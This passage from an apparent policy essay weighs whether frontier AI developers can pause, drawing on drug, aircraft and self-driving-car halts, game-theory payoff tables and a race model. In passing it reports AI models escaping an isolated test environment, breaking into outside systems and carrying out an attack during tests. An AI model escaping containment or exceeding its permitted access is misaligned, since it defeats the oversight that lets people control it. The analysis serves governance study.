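Biologists and vaccine makers met most of these conditions, and both groups kept their word. The sellers of facial recognition met none, and police could keep buying from others. Microsoft managed without a clear test or cooperative rivals because it dominated its market. Four cases are too few to establish how much each condition matters, but a common funder or regulator seems to have mattered most in making a halt last. It kept biologists complying after many had stopped believing in the danger, and it kept vaccine makers from profiting by abandoning the halt.

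Frontier AI only partly meets the first condition and meets none of the others. A handful of companies build the most capable models, but developers of open-weight models are not far behind. Companies do not yet have a test for whether a model is safe enough to release. Investors and customers fund AI developers but have no common rule to enforce, and the US government's review of new models is voluntary. When OpenAI stopped training in 2026, its main rivals did not join it.

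AI companies already use a form of graded containment in their safety frameworks. Their isolated test environments serve the same purpose as laboratory walls, although OpenAI's models got out of one in July 2026. The companies have no proven equivalent of the weakened bacterium, which would be a model that is harmless if it escapes.

In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004), Berg expected a conference like Asilomar to fail on later disputes, because economic self-interest and conflicts over values had made them much harder to settle. He credited Asilomar's success to speed and to the fact that the scientists doing the research raised the alarm themselves, before entrenched opposition had formed. AI researchers have also raised the alarm themselves, but their companies already have products to sell and investors to repay. The biologists of 1974 mostly risked losing a few months in a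 race for scientific credit, and their competitors had stopped as well.

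## Halts imposed by regulators on medicines, aircraft and self-driving cars

A voluntary halt lasts only as long as its participants want it to, but a regulator can stop a product against its maker's wishes. Amodei wants governments to have that power over frontier models, which he compares with drugs, aircraft and cars. American regulators have halted products in all three industries, though not always in time to prevent harm.

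### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal patented thalidomide in 1954 and sold it as a sedative that supposedly had no side effects. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Richardson-Merrell, which held the American licence, applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in September 1960, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The application looked routine because Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*.

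The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist it had recently hired. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the agency objected. Kelsey returned the application as incomplete, and the 60 days restarted each time the company resubmitted it. According to the FDA, the company kept sending what it considered proof of safety, but she insisted on scientifically reliable evidence. After reading a British report of nerve damage in long-term users, she also asked whether the drug could harm a fetus.

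In late 1961 researchers in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to babies born with severely shortened limbs, and the company that had applied to sell the drug in the United States later withdrew its application. WETA counts more than 2,500 affected babies in Germany and 17 in the United States.

Kelsey had not predicted that thalidomide would cause birth defects. She could refuse to approve it until the company supplied good evidence of its safety, and during the delay, reports of birth defects came from countries that had already allowed its sale. If every country had refused the drug, researchers would have had to discover the danger through tests on pregnant animals, which few companies then carried out.

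The FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide also stopped only its sale. About 20,000 Americans took the drug in what *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* calls an unregulated clinical trial. The company had given the pills to doctors, who handed them to patients, and the FDA had little control over such trials. An AI company could weaken a release halt in the same way by giving an unapproved model to thousands of "testers".

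### The 1962 law and the trial phases

Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Besides showing that a drug was safe, companies now had to provide substantial evidence that it worked, as FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* explains. They also had to wait for the agency to approve a drug, whereas before they could sell it if the agency did not object, and they had to report side effects after it went on sale.

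Thalidomide worked well as a sedative, so requiring proof of efficacy was an odd response to it. But a drug that does nothing isn't worth any risk, and when the FDA reviewed the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it found about a third of them ineffective.

Developers now usually test a drug on animals and then on people in phases. The numbers below are the FDA's rough guide.

| Phase | Who takes the drug | Main purpose | Share of drugs that go on |
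|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers | Find a safe dose | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Look for signs that it works, and for side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment | 25% to 30% |
| 4 | The public, after approval | Detect rare or delayed harm | Not applicable |

About six of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. The vaccine makers who signed the 2020 pledge promised to finish phase 3. The trial phases resemble a staged release, except that a company needs the regulator's permission to sell the drug and expects most of its candidates to fail.

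### The cost of waiting for approval

Critics soon argued that the 1962 law was keeping good drugs from patients. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen from more than 40 a year to about 16. He estimated that the law cost consumers as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines. The same year William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, described a "drug lag" between the United States and Britain. Among drugs introduced since 1962, nearly four times as many were available only in Britain as only in the United States.

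Neither figure shows how many patients died. Some of the missing drugs would have been useless, and drug companies everywhere were finding fewer new ones. In 1978, the economist Henry Grabowski and colleagues tried to allow for this wider decline by comparing the United States with Britain. They found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. Regulation probably explains part of the American decline, but not all of it.

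The heart drug practolol shows how hard it is to count the lives lost when a medicine's approval is delayed. Wardell estimated that the drug, already available in Britain, could save 10,000 Americans a year. British doctors then found that it damaged some patients' eyes and caused severe scarring in the abdomen, and the manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. The delay had kept Americans from the drug's benefits but also from these injuries.

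In 1985, Dale Gieringer estimated in the journal of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the FDA's delays caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths a decade, while its extra caution compared with other countries saved 5,000 to 10,000 lives. The range for deaths is wide because the total depends on how many lives each delayed drug would have saved, but even the lowest estimate is about twice his highest estimate of lives saved. However, he was comparing the FDA with foreign regulators, so his figures don't support having no regulator at all.

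Better evidence comes from 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. Approvals became much faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that this had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000. Much of the earlier delay had therefore been time applications spent waiting for a reviewer, which did not protect patients. However, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found, also in 2008, that drugs approved just before the agency's new deadlines were more likely to run into safety problems later.

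An approval agency for AI could cause the same kind of waste if it had too few qualified staff. Critics say FDA officials have an incentive to delay, because approving a harmful drug can end a career but few people trace a death to a late approval. Officials at an AI agency would face the same incentive. Amodei wants stricter rules for AI but faster approval for drugs, partly because he expects AI to make drugs safer and more predictable.

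### How the Boeing 737 MAX stayed in the air

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul jet with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. The following summer American Airlines, a loyal customer, ordered hundreds of Airbus planes, and Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead. Congressional investigators later listed financial pressure to compete with Airbus first among their preliminary findings, according to JURIST's *US House report faults Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX failures* (2020).

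The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could repeatedly force a level aircraft into a dive.

Several features of the approval process helped this fault get through. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the MAX as a variant of a design it first approved in 1967, so Boeing did not have to meet every modern requirement. The agency also delegated much of the checking to about 1,500 Boeing employees, overseen by about 45 FAA staff. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development without making sure the relevant FAA officials understood the change, and it removed the system from the pilots' manual.

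Boeing had a commercial reason to play down MCAS, a new flight control system on the MAX. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if pilots needed simulator training to move to the MAX, and the FAA might have required that training because of the new system. Boeing also assumed that pilots would react to a fault within about four seconds, but in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

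The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) recounts that MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, had pushed the nose down more than 20 times because of a faulty sensor. The same aircraft had nearly crashed the day before. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit had recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use, but the captain did not record this in the maintenance log.

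The FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, although the agency could have grounded the plane at that point. An FAA analysis that December estimated that without a repair the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or roughly one every three years. The analysis assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly.

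A second MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019, less than five months after the first. It went down six minutes after take-off, again because of a faulty sensor and MCAS, and 157 people died. China grounded the model the next day and Europe the day after. The FAA followed on 13 March and did not let the MAX fly again until November 2020.

By January 2020 Boeing had dismissed its chief executive and estimated the direct cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion. Grounding the MAX in November 2018 would also have been expensive, because Boeing would still have had to repair the software and compensate airlines. But fewer planes were in service then, and the 157 people on the Ethiopian flight would not have been on a MAX.

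The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, and its Republican members called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The finding that Boeing misled its regulator has independent support, because Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

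Boeing and the FAA suggested that the plane had complied with the regulations. If so, the regulations were at fault, as the committee concluded. Aviation's very low accident rates depend on calculations about parts that engineers understand, but in this case the calculation included a wrong assumption about pilots. The case is also relevant to Amodei's proposal to let authorised private organisations test AI models. Unlike Boeing's delegated staff, these testers would be independent of the developer, but they would still need a regulator with enough experts to notice when a developer had left something out.

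### Uber and Cruise stop, and Waymo continues

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and with each change it lost track of where she was heading. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crossings. The employee who was supposed to take over had been watching a video.

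Uber immediately stopped testing on public roads in every city, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. The company resumed in December on a short route in Pittsburgh, with two employees in each car. That same month Waymo, a rival owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, launched a paid taxi service in the suburbs of Phoenix, near where Herzberg had died. Two years later Uber gave up its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora. The crash, the pandemic and Uber's heavy losses all contributed to that decision.

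Cruise, which General Motors controlled, was Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. KQED reported that the DMV acted partly because Cruise had not disclosed the full details of the collision. The agency's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) said there was "no set time for a suspension".

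Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and lost its chief executive within weeks. It was starting to resume them when GM closed the taxi business in December 2024, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. GM (2024) blamed the time and money needed to expand and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market". The suspension had made both problems worse. Waymo kept expanding while Cruise's cars were off the road, and by late 2024 was providing more than 150,000 paid rides a week.

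Waymo has grown a lot since. Investors valued it at $126 billion in February 2026, when it provided over 400,000 rides a week, and by October it operated in 15 American cities, as Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. It is not clearly profitable, since the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million.

These cases support the fear that a company that stops will lose its market to one that doesn't. But Uber and Cruise stopped because their cars had hurt people, which gave customers and investors good reason to prefer Waymo. California suspended only Cruise, the company at fault, so a rival with a better record benefited. In AI, people usually worry that a careful company will stop by choice and a careless one will benefit.

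### Waymo's own halts in 2026

Waymo also paused freeway driving in May 2026 after several of its cars entered sections closed for construction (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars to update their software (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). Waymo returned to the freeways in late July, but on 5 November three of its cars drove into another closed section, near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo car tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway.

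On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The company must prove that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and similar hazards before they can return (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, although the order did not require it to (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It still offers rides on ordinary streets and is testing its cars on freeways with a specialist on board.

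The first pause did Waymo relatively little harm. Its California rides fell from a peak of about 330,000 a week in April to about 288,000 in July and August, then reached a record 357,000 in September, according to Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The freeway pause may not explain the whole dip. Still, a company that can withdraw the faulty part of its service and keep selling the rest is in a much better position than Cruise was.

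Waymo itself decided when the May problem was fixed, and the same fault recurred about three months after its cars returned. This time the regulator will judge the repair. Like Waymo the first time, OpenAI decided alone when its new safeguards were good enough to end its two training pauses in 2026.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI companies have the same reasons as Boeing and Cruise to move quickly and disclose little. An AI regulator would depend on developers for information, much as Kelsey depended on Richardson-Merrell, and would need the authority to refuse a product when the information was poor. It could also learn from the DMV, which named the incidents behind its order, restricted only freeway driving, and told Waymo what it had to prove. By contrast, the US government's directive to Anthropic in June 2026 did not specify the fault.

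The comparison with medicines is weaker on testing. A drug trial can count deaths or heart attacks in two groups of patients, and people broadly agree on what the results mean. AI developers have useful tests for particular abilities, such as finding software flaws, but no accepted test for whether a model will stay under human control. Drug regulators did not begin with agreed tests either, because the 1962 law required "substantial evidence" and scientists and officials worked out what would qualify in the following years. That precedent supports giving an AI regulator its powers before the tests are perfect, though some of its early decisions would be bad.

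Medicine and aircraft regulators also approve a fixed product. A pill contains the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, and an aircraft maker needs approval to change a certified design. An AI developer can alter a model's behaviour after approval by retraining it, changing its instructions or connecting it to new tools. OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face attack showed that the instructions and software around a model can make it far less dangerous, so approving the model alone would leave out much of what determines the risk. Self-driving cars are the closest parallel, because their makers also update the software after receiving a permit.

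Even so, outsiders can track how often the cars fail. Hubbard reports that Waymo had 6.0 collisions per million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, counting any contact, however slight. Deaths are rarer, so their rate takes longer to measure. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. At its recent rate of 33.3 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need about two years to drive that far in California.

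AI has no measure of use comparable to miles driven, because a model's responses to a million recipe requests are almost useless for predicting how it will respond to the next request for help with a virus. Regulators also cannot wait for a few catastrophes so that they can calculate how often they happen.

New versions also arrive much faster in AI than in aircraft or medicine. Boeing took more than five years to get the MAX from launch to certification, and a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory system. A seven-year review of GPT-2 that began when OpenAI announced it in February 2019 would have ended in February 2026. Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in about three months. A full review of each version would be out of date before it ended, so an AI regulator would need something closer to California's permits for self-driving cars. The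 DMV can restrict those within days of an incident while the company keeps operating elsewhere.

National borders protect people from dangerous medicines and vehicles far better than from dangerous AI. Kelsey kept most Americans from taking thalidomide while Germans were still buying it, and China grounded the MAX without asking the FAA. A government can also order a company to stop serving a model to people in its country, but they can still download open weights from abroad, and a criminal can use a model hosted in one country to attack a hospital in another. If the regulator in the hospital's country blocked that model, hospitals there couldn't use it to find their own security weaknesses, but the attacker could still use it.

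## Whether a company that pauses alone achieves anything

A company that pauses alone stops only its own product, whereas a regulator can stop every seller in its country. Opponents of a lone pause argue that rivals will soon release an equivalent model, so the public faces the same danger a few weeks or months later. Meanwhile, the company that paused loses revenue, engineers who want to work on the best models, and influence over how others build AI. This objection has persuaded even some people who are among the most worried about AI. Anthropic relied on it in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause.

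### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment, regardless of what rivals did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

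Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. The policy attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which each party acts sensibly for itself and all end up worse off. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

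Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons in its announcement. Its models now passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence was too unclear to persuade them. Politics in Washington had also moved towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, one company might be unable to put some of the safeguards in place alone, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

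The practical reasons are weaker than the collective action argument, because only the behaviour of rivals explains why Anthropic should continue without adequate safeguards. Ambiguous tests would be as much of a problem for a joint pause as for a lone one. And a company that promises to stop when it lacks adequate safeguards should expect to stop if they turn out to be impossible, since the promise was meant for that situation.

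Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought its policy change broke its word, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. A board member defended the change as more flexible than tying the company to the mast. But Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens, and a promise to pause similarly protects a company from later temptation.

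Version 3.0 kept two narrower duties to delay, both concerning "highly capable" models. Anthropic defines these roughly as models that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. The duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
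- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither duty applies when a careless competitor is close behind, whereas the 2023 promise would have required a pause even then. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May, according to its list of versions.

Jack Clark and Marina Favaro proposed a way to pause globally in Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*. The report said the company would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. It said a pause by one company alone "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion that Anthropic wanted.

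Five days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) calls this a misalignment between the company's words and its conduct. That is a little harsh, because Anthropic's condition for pausing was that its rivals stop too, and none had. But a company that makes this kind of promise doesn't have to give up anything until all the others agree.

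### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI had made room for competition ten months before Anthropic did. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the case in which another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area, provided that it has rigorously confirmed what the rival did and meets three conditions:

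- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It admits publicly that it is making the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause. The third condition is the weakest, because it lets the least careful developer set the minimum. If a rival's filters stopped 20% of dangerous requests, filters that stopped 30% would satisfy it. OpenAI would still have to meet the first condition, but it judges for itself whether it has. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

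The reasoning behind the clause is sound for some kinds of misuse. If a criminal can already get working instructions from one company's model, a second model that gives the same instructions adds little danger. The general competitive objection is also sound in these cases, because a company that pauses alone cannot keep an ability from criminals who can buy it elsewhere.

Accidents and loss of control differ from misuse because each company's models add their own risk. Suppose two companies' models each have an independent 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. If one company stops both training and internal use, the chance falls by about half, to 1%, unless the other company speeds up or becomes less careful in response. The objection to pausing alone is therefore much stronger against a pause meant to prevent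 misuse than against one meant to prevent an accident.

### Why a company releases whatever its rival does

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others do, makes the objection more precise. In this example, two companies each have a powerful model and must choose whether to release it or pause. The first number in each cell of the table is the company's own payoff, and the second is its rival's.

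| | Rival pauses | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Company releases | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival pauses, the company gets 4 by releasing and 3 by pausing. If the rival releases, the company gets 1 by releasing and 0 by pausing alone, the worst result in the table. Releasing is the better choice either way, so both companies release and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 from pausing together. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither company has to be greedy or reckless for both to release.

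Now suppose that any company that releases can expect to pay a liability cost, *L*, for the harm its model does. A lone releaser gets 4 − *L*, which is less than 3 when *L* is greater than 1. If both release, each gets 1 − *L*, which is less than 0 when *L* is greater than 1. Once the cost exceeds 1, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does. With a cost of 2, the table becomes:

| | Rival pauses | Rival releases |
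|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Company releases | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

With liability, the companies no longer need an agreement, or even to trust each other. A fine, a lost insurance policy or a customer boycott would have the same effect if it cost them enough.

Anthropic's June statement implies a different set of payoffs. In the first table, a company whose rival pauses does best by releasing, but Anthropic expects that it would pause too. If it means this, it values releasing alone at less than the 3 it gets when both pause, say at 2, perhaps because it fears the model could do terrible harm. It would then pause if its rival paused and release if its rival released. Such a company would stop without the threat of punishment if it had good evidence that the others had stopped.

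Companies face this choice again with each new model. Suppose the payoffs in the first table apply to every round, and each company pauses until the other releases, then releases in every later round. A company that releases first gets 4 once and then 1 in each later round, instead of 3 every time. If the chance of another round is *d*, pausing gives a higher expected total when 3/(1 − *d*) is greater than 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*), which is true when *d* is greater than one-third. Two companies that expect to compete for years could therefore both pause out of self-interest.

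This works only if each company can see what the other has done. Releases are public, but a company can train a model in secret. It also fails if one round might decide the contest permanently, because there would be no later round in which to retaliate. Anthropic wrote in June that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead", and a self-improving model could make that lead permanent.

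### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses a contest in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University published the paper.

Each of *n* teams has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Each then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

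A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Take the case in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All the teams choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. It also loses *ε*/*n*, because it might have won anyway and would now do so less safely. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives

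*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or complete safety if that figure is above 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. If capability matters more than risk-taking (a high *μ*), safety rises, because a team gains little by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Setting *μ* to 1 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

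| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The direction of the changes is more useful than the percentages, which are not forecasts because nobody can measure enmity or capability on these scales. Unexpectedly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its precautions to stay in front.

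When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by enmity. If the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.5, it can keep its safety level as high as 0.4. If it were any more careful, the second team could overtake it by being reckless and would consider the extra danger worthwhile. With a lead of 0.5, the leader could be completely safe. In this model, the leader therefore has to accept less safety as a rival catches up.

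The model only partly supports the competitive objection. If one of five bitterly opposed teams drops out, the chance of disaster in the first column falls from 80% to 75%, so withdrawing alone does some good. But the model treats every team as a careful company under pressure, with the same values as the others, so it doesn't cover Anthropic's worry that careful companies will pause while careless ones carry on.

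Armstrong and colleagues mention that a fuller version of their model could include uncertain information, different levels of enmity and gradual moves by each team. The model also leaves out courts, customers and regulators. It assumes that precautions only slow a team down, although a more reliable AI product may sell better and one company can use another's published safety methods. It also assumes that only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, but in 2026 AI models from four developers broke into outside systems when no developer had won.

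In the model, the race also has an end, after which the losers no longer matter. Some critics of Anthropic's June report doubt that AI development has one. According to Fudan University, Gary Marcus argued that the company had described faster programming under human supervision, which is very different from a machine that improves itself. Yann LeCun pointed to physical limits on the speed of self-improvement. If they are right, a company that falls three months behind can catch up later, as companies in most industries do, and it loses much less by pausing alone than the model implies.

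### Customers and liability as reasons to wait

Mark Zuckerberg denies that there is a dilemma. Replying on 15 September 2026 to Amodei's call for a slowdown, he wrote that laboratories have a strong natural incentive to make their models behave, because "people won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them" (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He also said that companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, according to ABC News. He offered Meta's delay of its Muse agent as an example, but without details that outsiders could check. Later that month he told NBC News that a laboratory that sees problems should take whatever time it needs, and that there is "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right" (The Express Tribune (2026), *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*).

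Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, took a similar view on the day of Zuckerberg's post. He told a Salesforce conference that AI companies should "run as fast as they can". He also said that a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, and he called the choice between speed and safety a false one. Nvidia sells chips to companies throughout the industry, so it would lose sales in a general slowdown.

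Both men think a company can afford to pause alone, which contradicts Anthropic's reason for withdrawing its promise. In terms of the payoff tables, they believe lost customers and lawsuits already lower a careless company's payoff by more than 1.

A company that delays a release until it is safe may gain customers from a rival that doesn't, if the person harmed by an unsafe product is the customer, notices the harm and can easily go elsewhere. If an AI agent books the wrong flights or empties its user's bank account, the user will cancel the subscription and may sue. The company can identify the fault, estimate the cost of compensation and compare it with the cost of a delay. A business that buys a model for thousands of employees can demand test results before it signs.

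The argument is much weaker when the victim is not the customer. A model that faithfully follows a thief's instructions satisfies its user but can be dangerous to everyone else. If the thief attacks a hospital, the hospital may never have been a customer of the developer, so it can't respond by taking its business elsewhere. The Hugging Face attack also left no dissatisfied customer, because OpenAI's models carried it out during the company's own tests.

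Liability could make a company care about outsiders if it expects to pay for enough of the harm. Suppose a release does 5 units of expected harm to people outside the two companies. Pausing becomes the better choice only when the company's expected liability, *L*, exceeds 1, so the courts would have to make it pay for more than a fifth of the damage. They might not if nobody could trace an attack to a particular model, or if a judge blamed the criminal and not the developer. A company also cannot pay more than it has. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so even its whole value would not cover a fifth of the harm from a catastrophe that did $5 trillion of damage.

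Meta's own history is a mixed example. In August 2026 it agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of state attorneys general, who alleged that it had misled consumers about its platforms' potential harm to children and teenagers. This liability supports Zuckerberg's claim that companies have something to fear, but the settlement came almost three years after the states first sued in 2023. The young people in the case were also Meta's own users, whose displeasure is supposed to keep the company careful. If the allegations were true, market pressure failed to protect even them.

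The risk of losing customers or being sued can therefore explain why a company would delay a faulty agent to fix it, and Zuckerberg is right that companies do not need a treaty for that. The same risk gives a company much less reason to delay a model whose worst effects would fall on strangers, arrive years later or bankrupt the company.

### How far ahead the leaders are

How much a lone pause can achieve depends on how soon rivals can match the withheld model. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open-weight models with earlier scores by closed ones, and put Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. A Mozilla report estimated that Chinese open-weight models were about four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The gap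 may widen to as much as nine months, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), which cites export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers.

Benchmark scores can exaggerate how well a follower's model does real work, but customers have found followers' models useful. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue, which was then running at more than $65 billion a year. Fireworks, a company that runs models for other businesses, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. If a company withheld its next model, many competitors would be ready to serve its customers.

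A company with a 93-day lead has time for some of the delays that companies have tried. OpenAI's two-week training pause after the Hugging Face attack would use up about 15% of that lead, and the nine-week restriction on Claude Mythos Preview would use up about two-thirds. A ten-month delay, like Microsoft's with Recall, would last more than three times as long as the lead. Other closed models may catch up sooner than open ones. Other developers matched both GPT-2 and Mythos Preview within months.

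Halting a release and pausing training affect a company's lead differently. A company that halts a release but keeps training loses sales, but its unreleased models may stay as far ahead as before. The halt may even slow its followers, who cannot distil a model they have no access to. A company that pauses training loses ground to any rival that keeps training, but it can still earn money from its existing models. Amodei told the Salesforce conference that even if AI stopped improving, companies were using "maybe only 5% or 10%" of its possible value. If so, a company could stop training for some months and still increase sales of its existing models, at least until a rival offered something clearly better.

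### Meta's October models

On 12 October 2026 Meta introduced its Muse Wonder models and said it had caught up with the frontier (Bell, 2026, *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier*). The next day, *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) argued that the models had ended any hope of pacing the frontier. Forlini wrote that in game theory coordination is doomed if one party does not comply, and that Zuckerberg had rejected coordination only weeks before. She also asked whether the idea had ever been realistic.

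Meta's claim was too favorable to the company. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Muse Wonder at 44 on its intelligence index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, although the 44 is not for Meta's strongest version, Muse Wonder Full.

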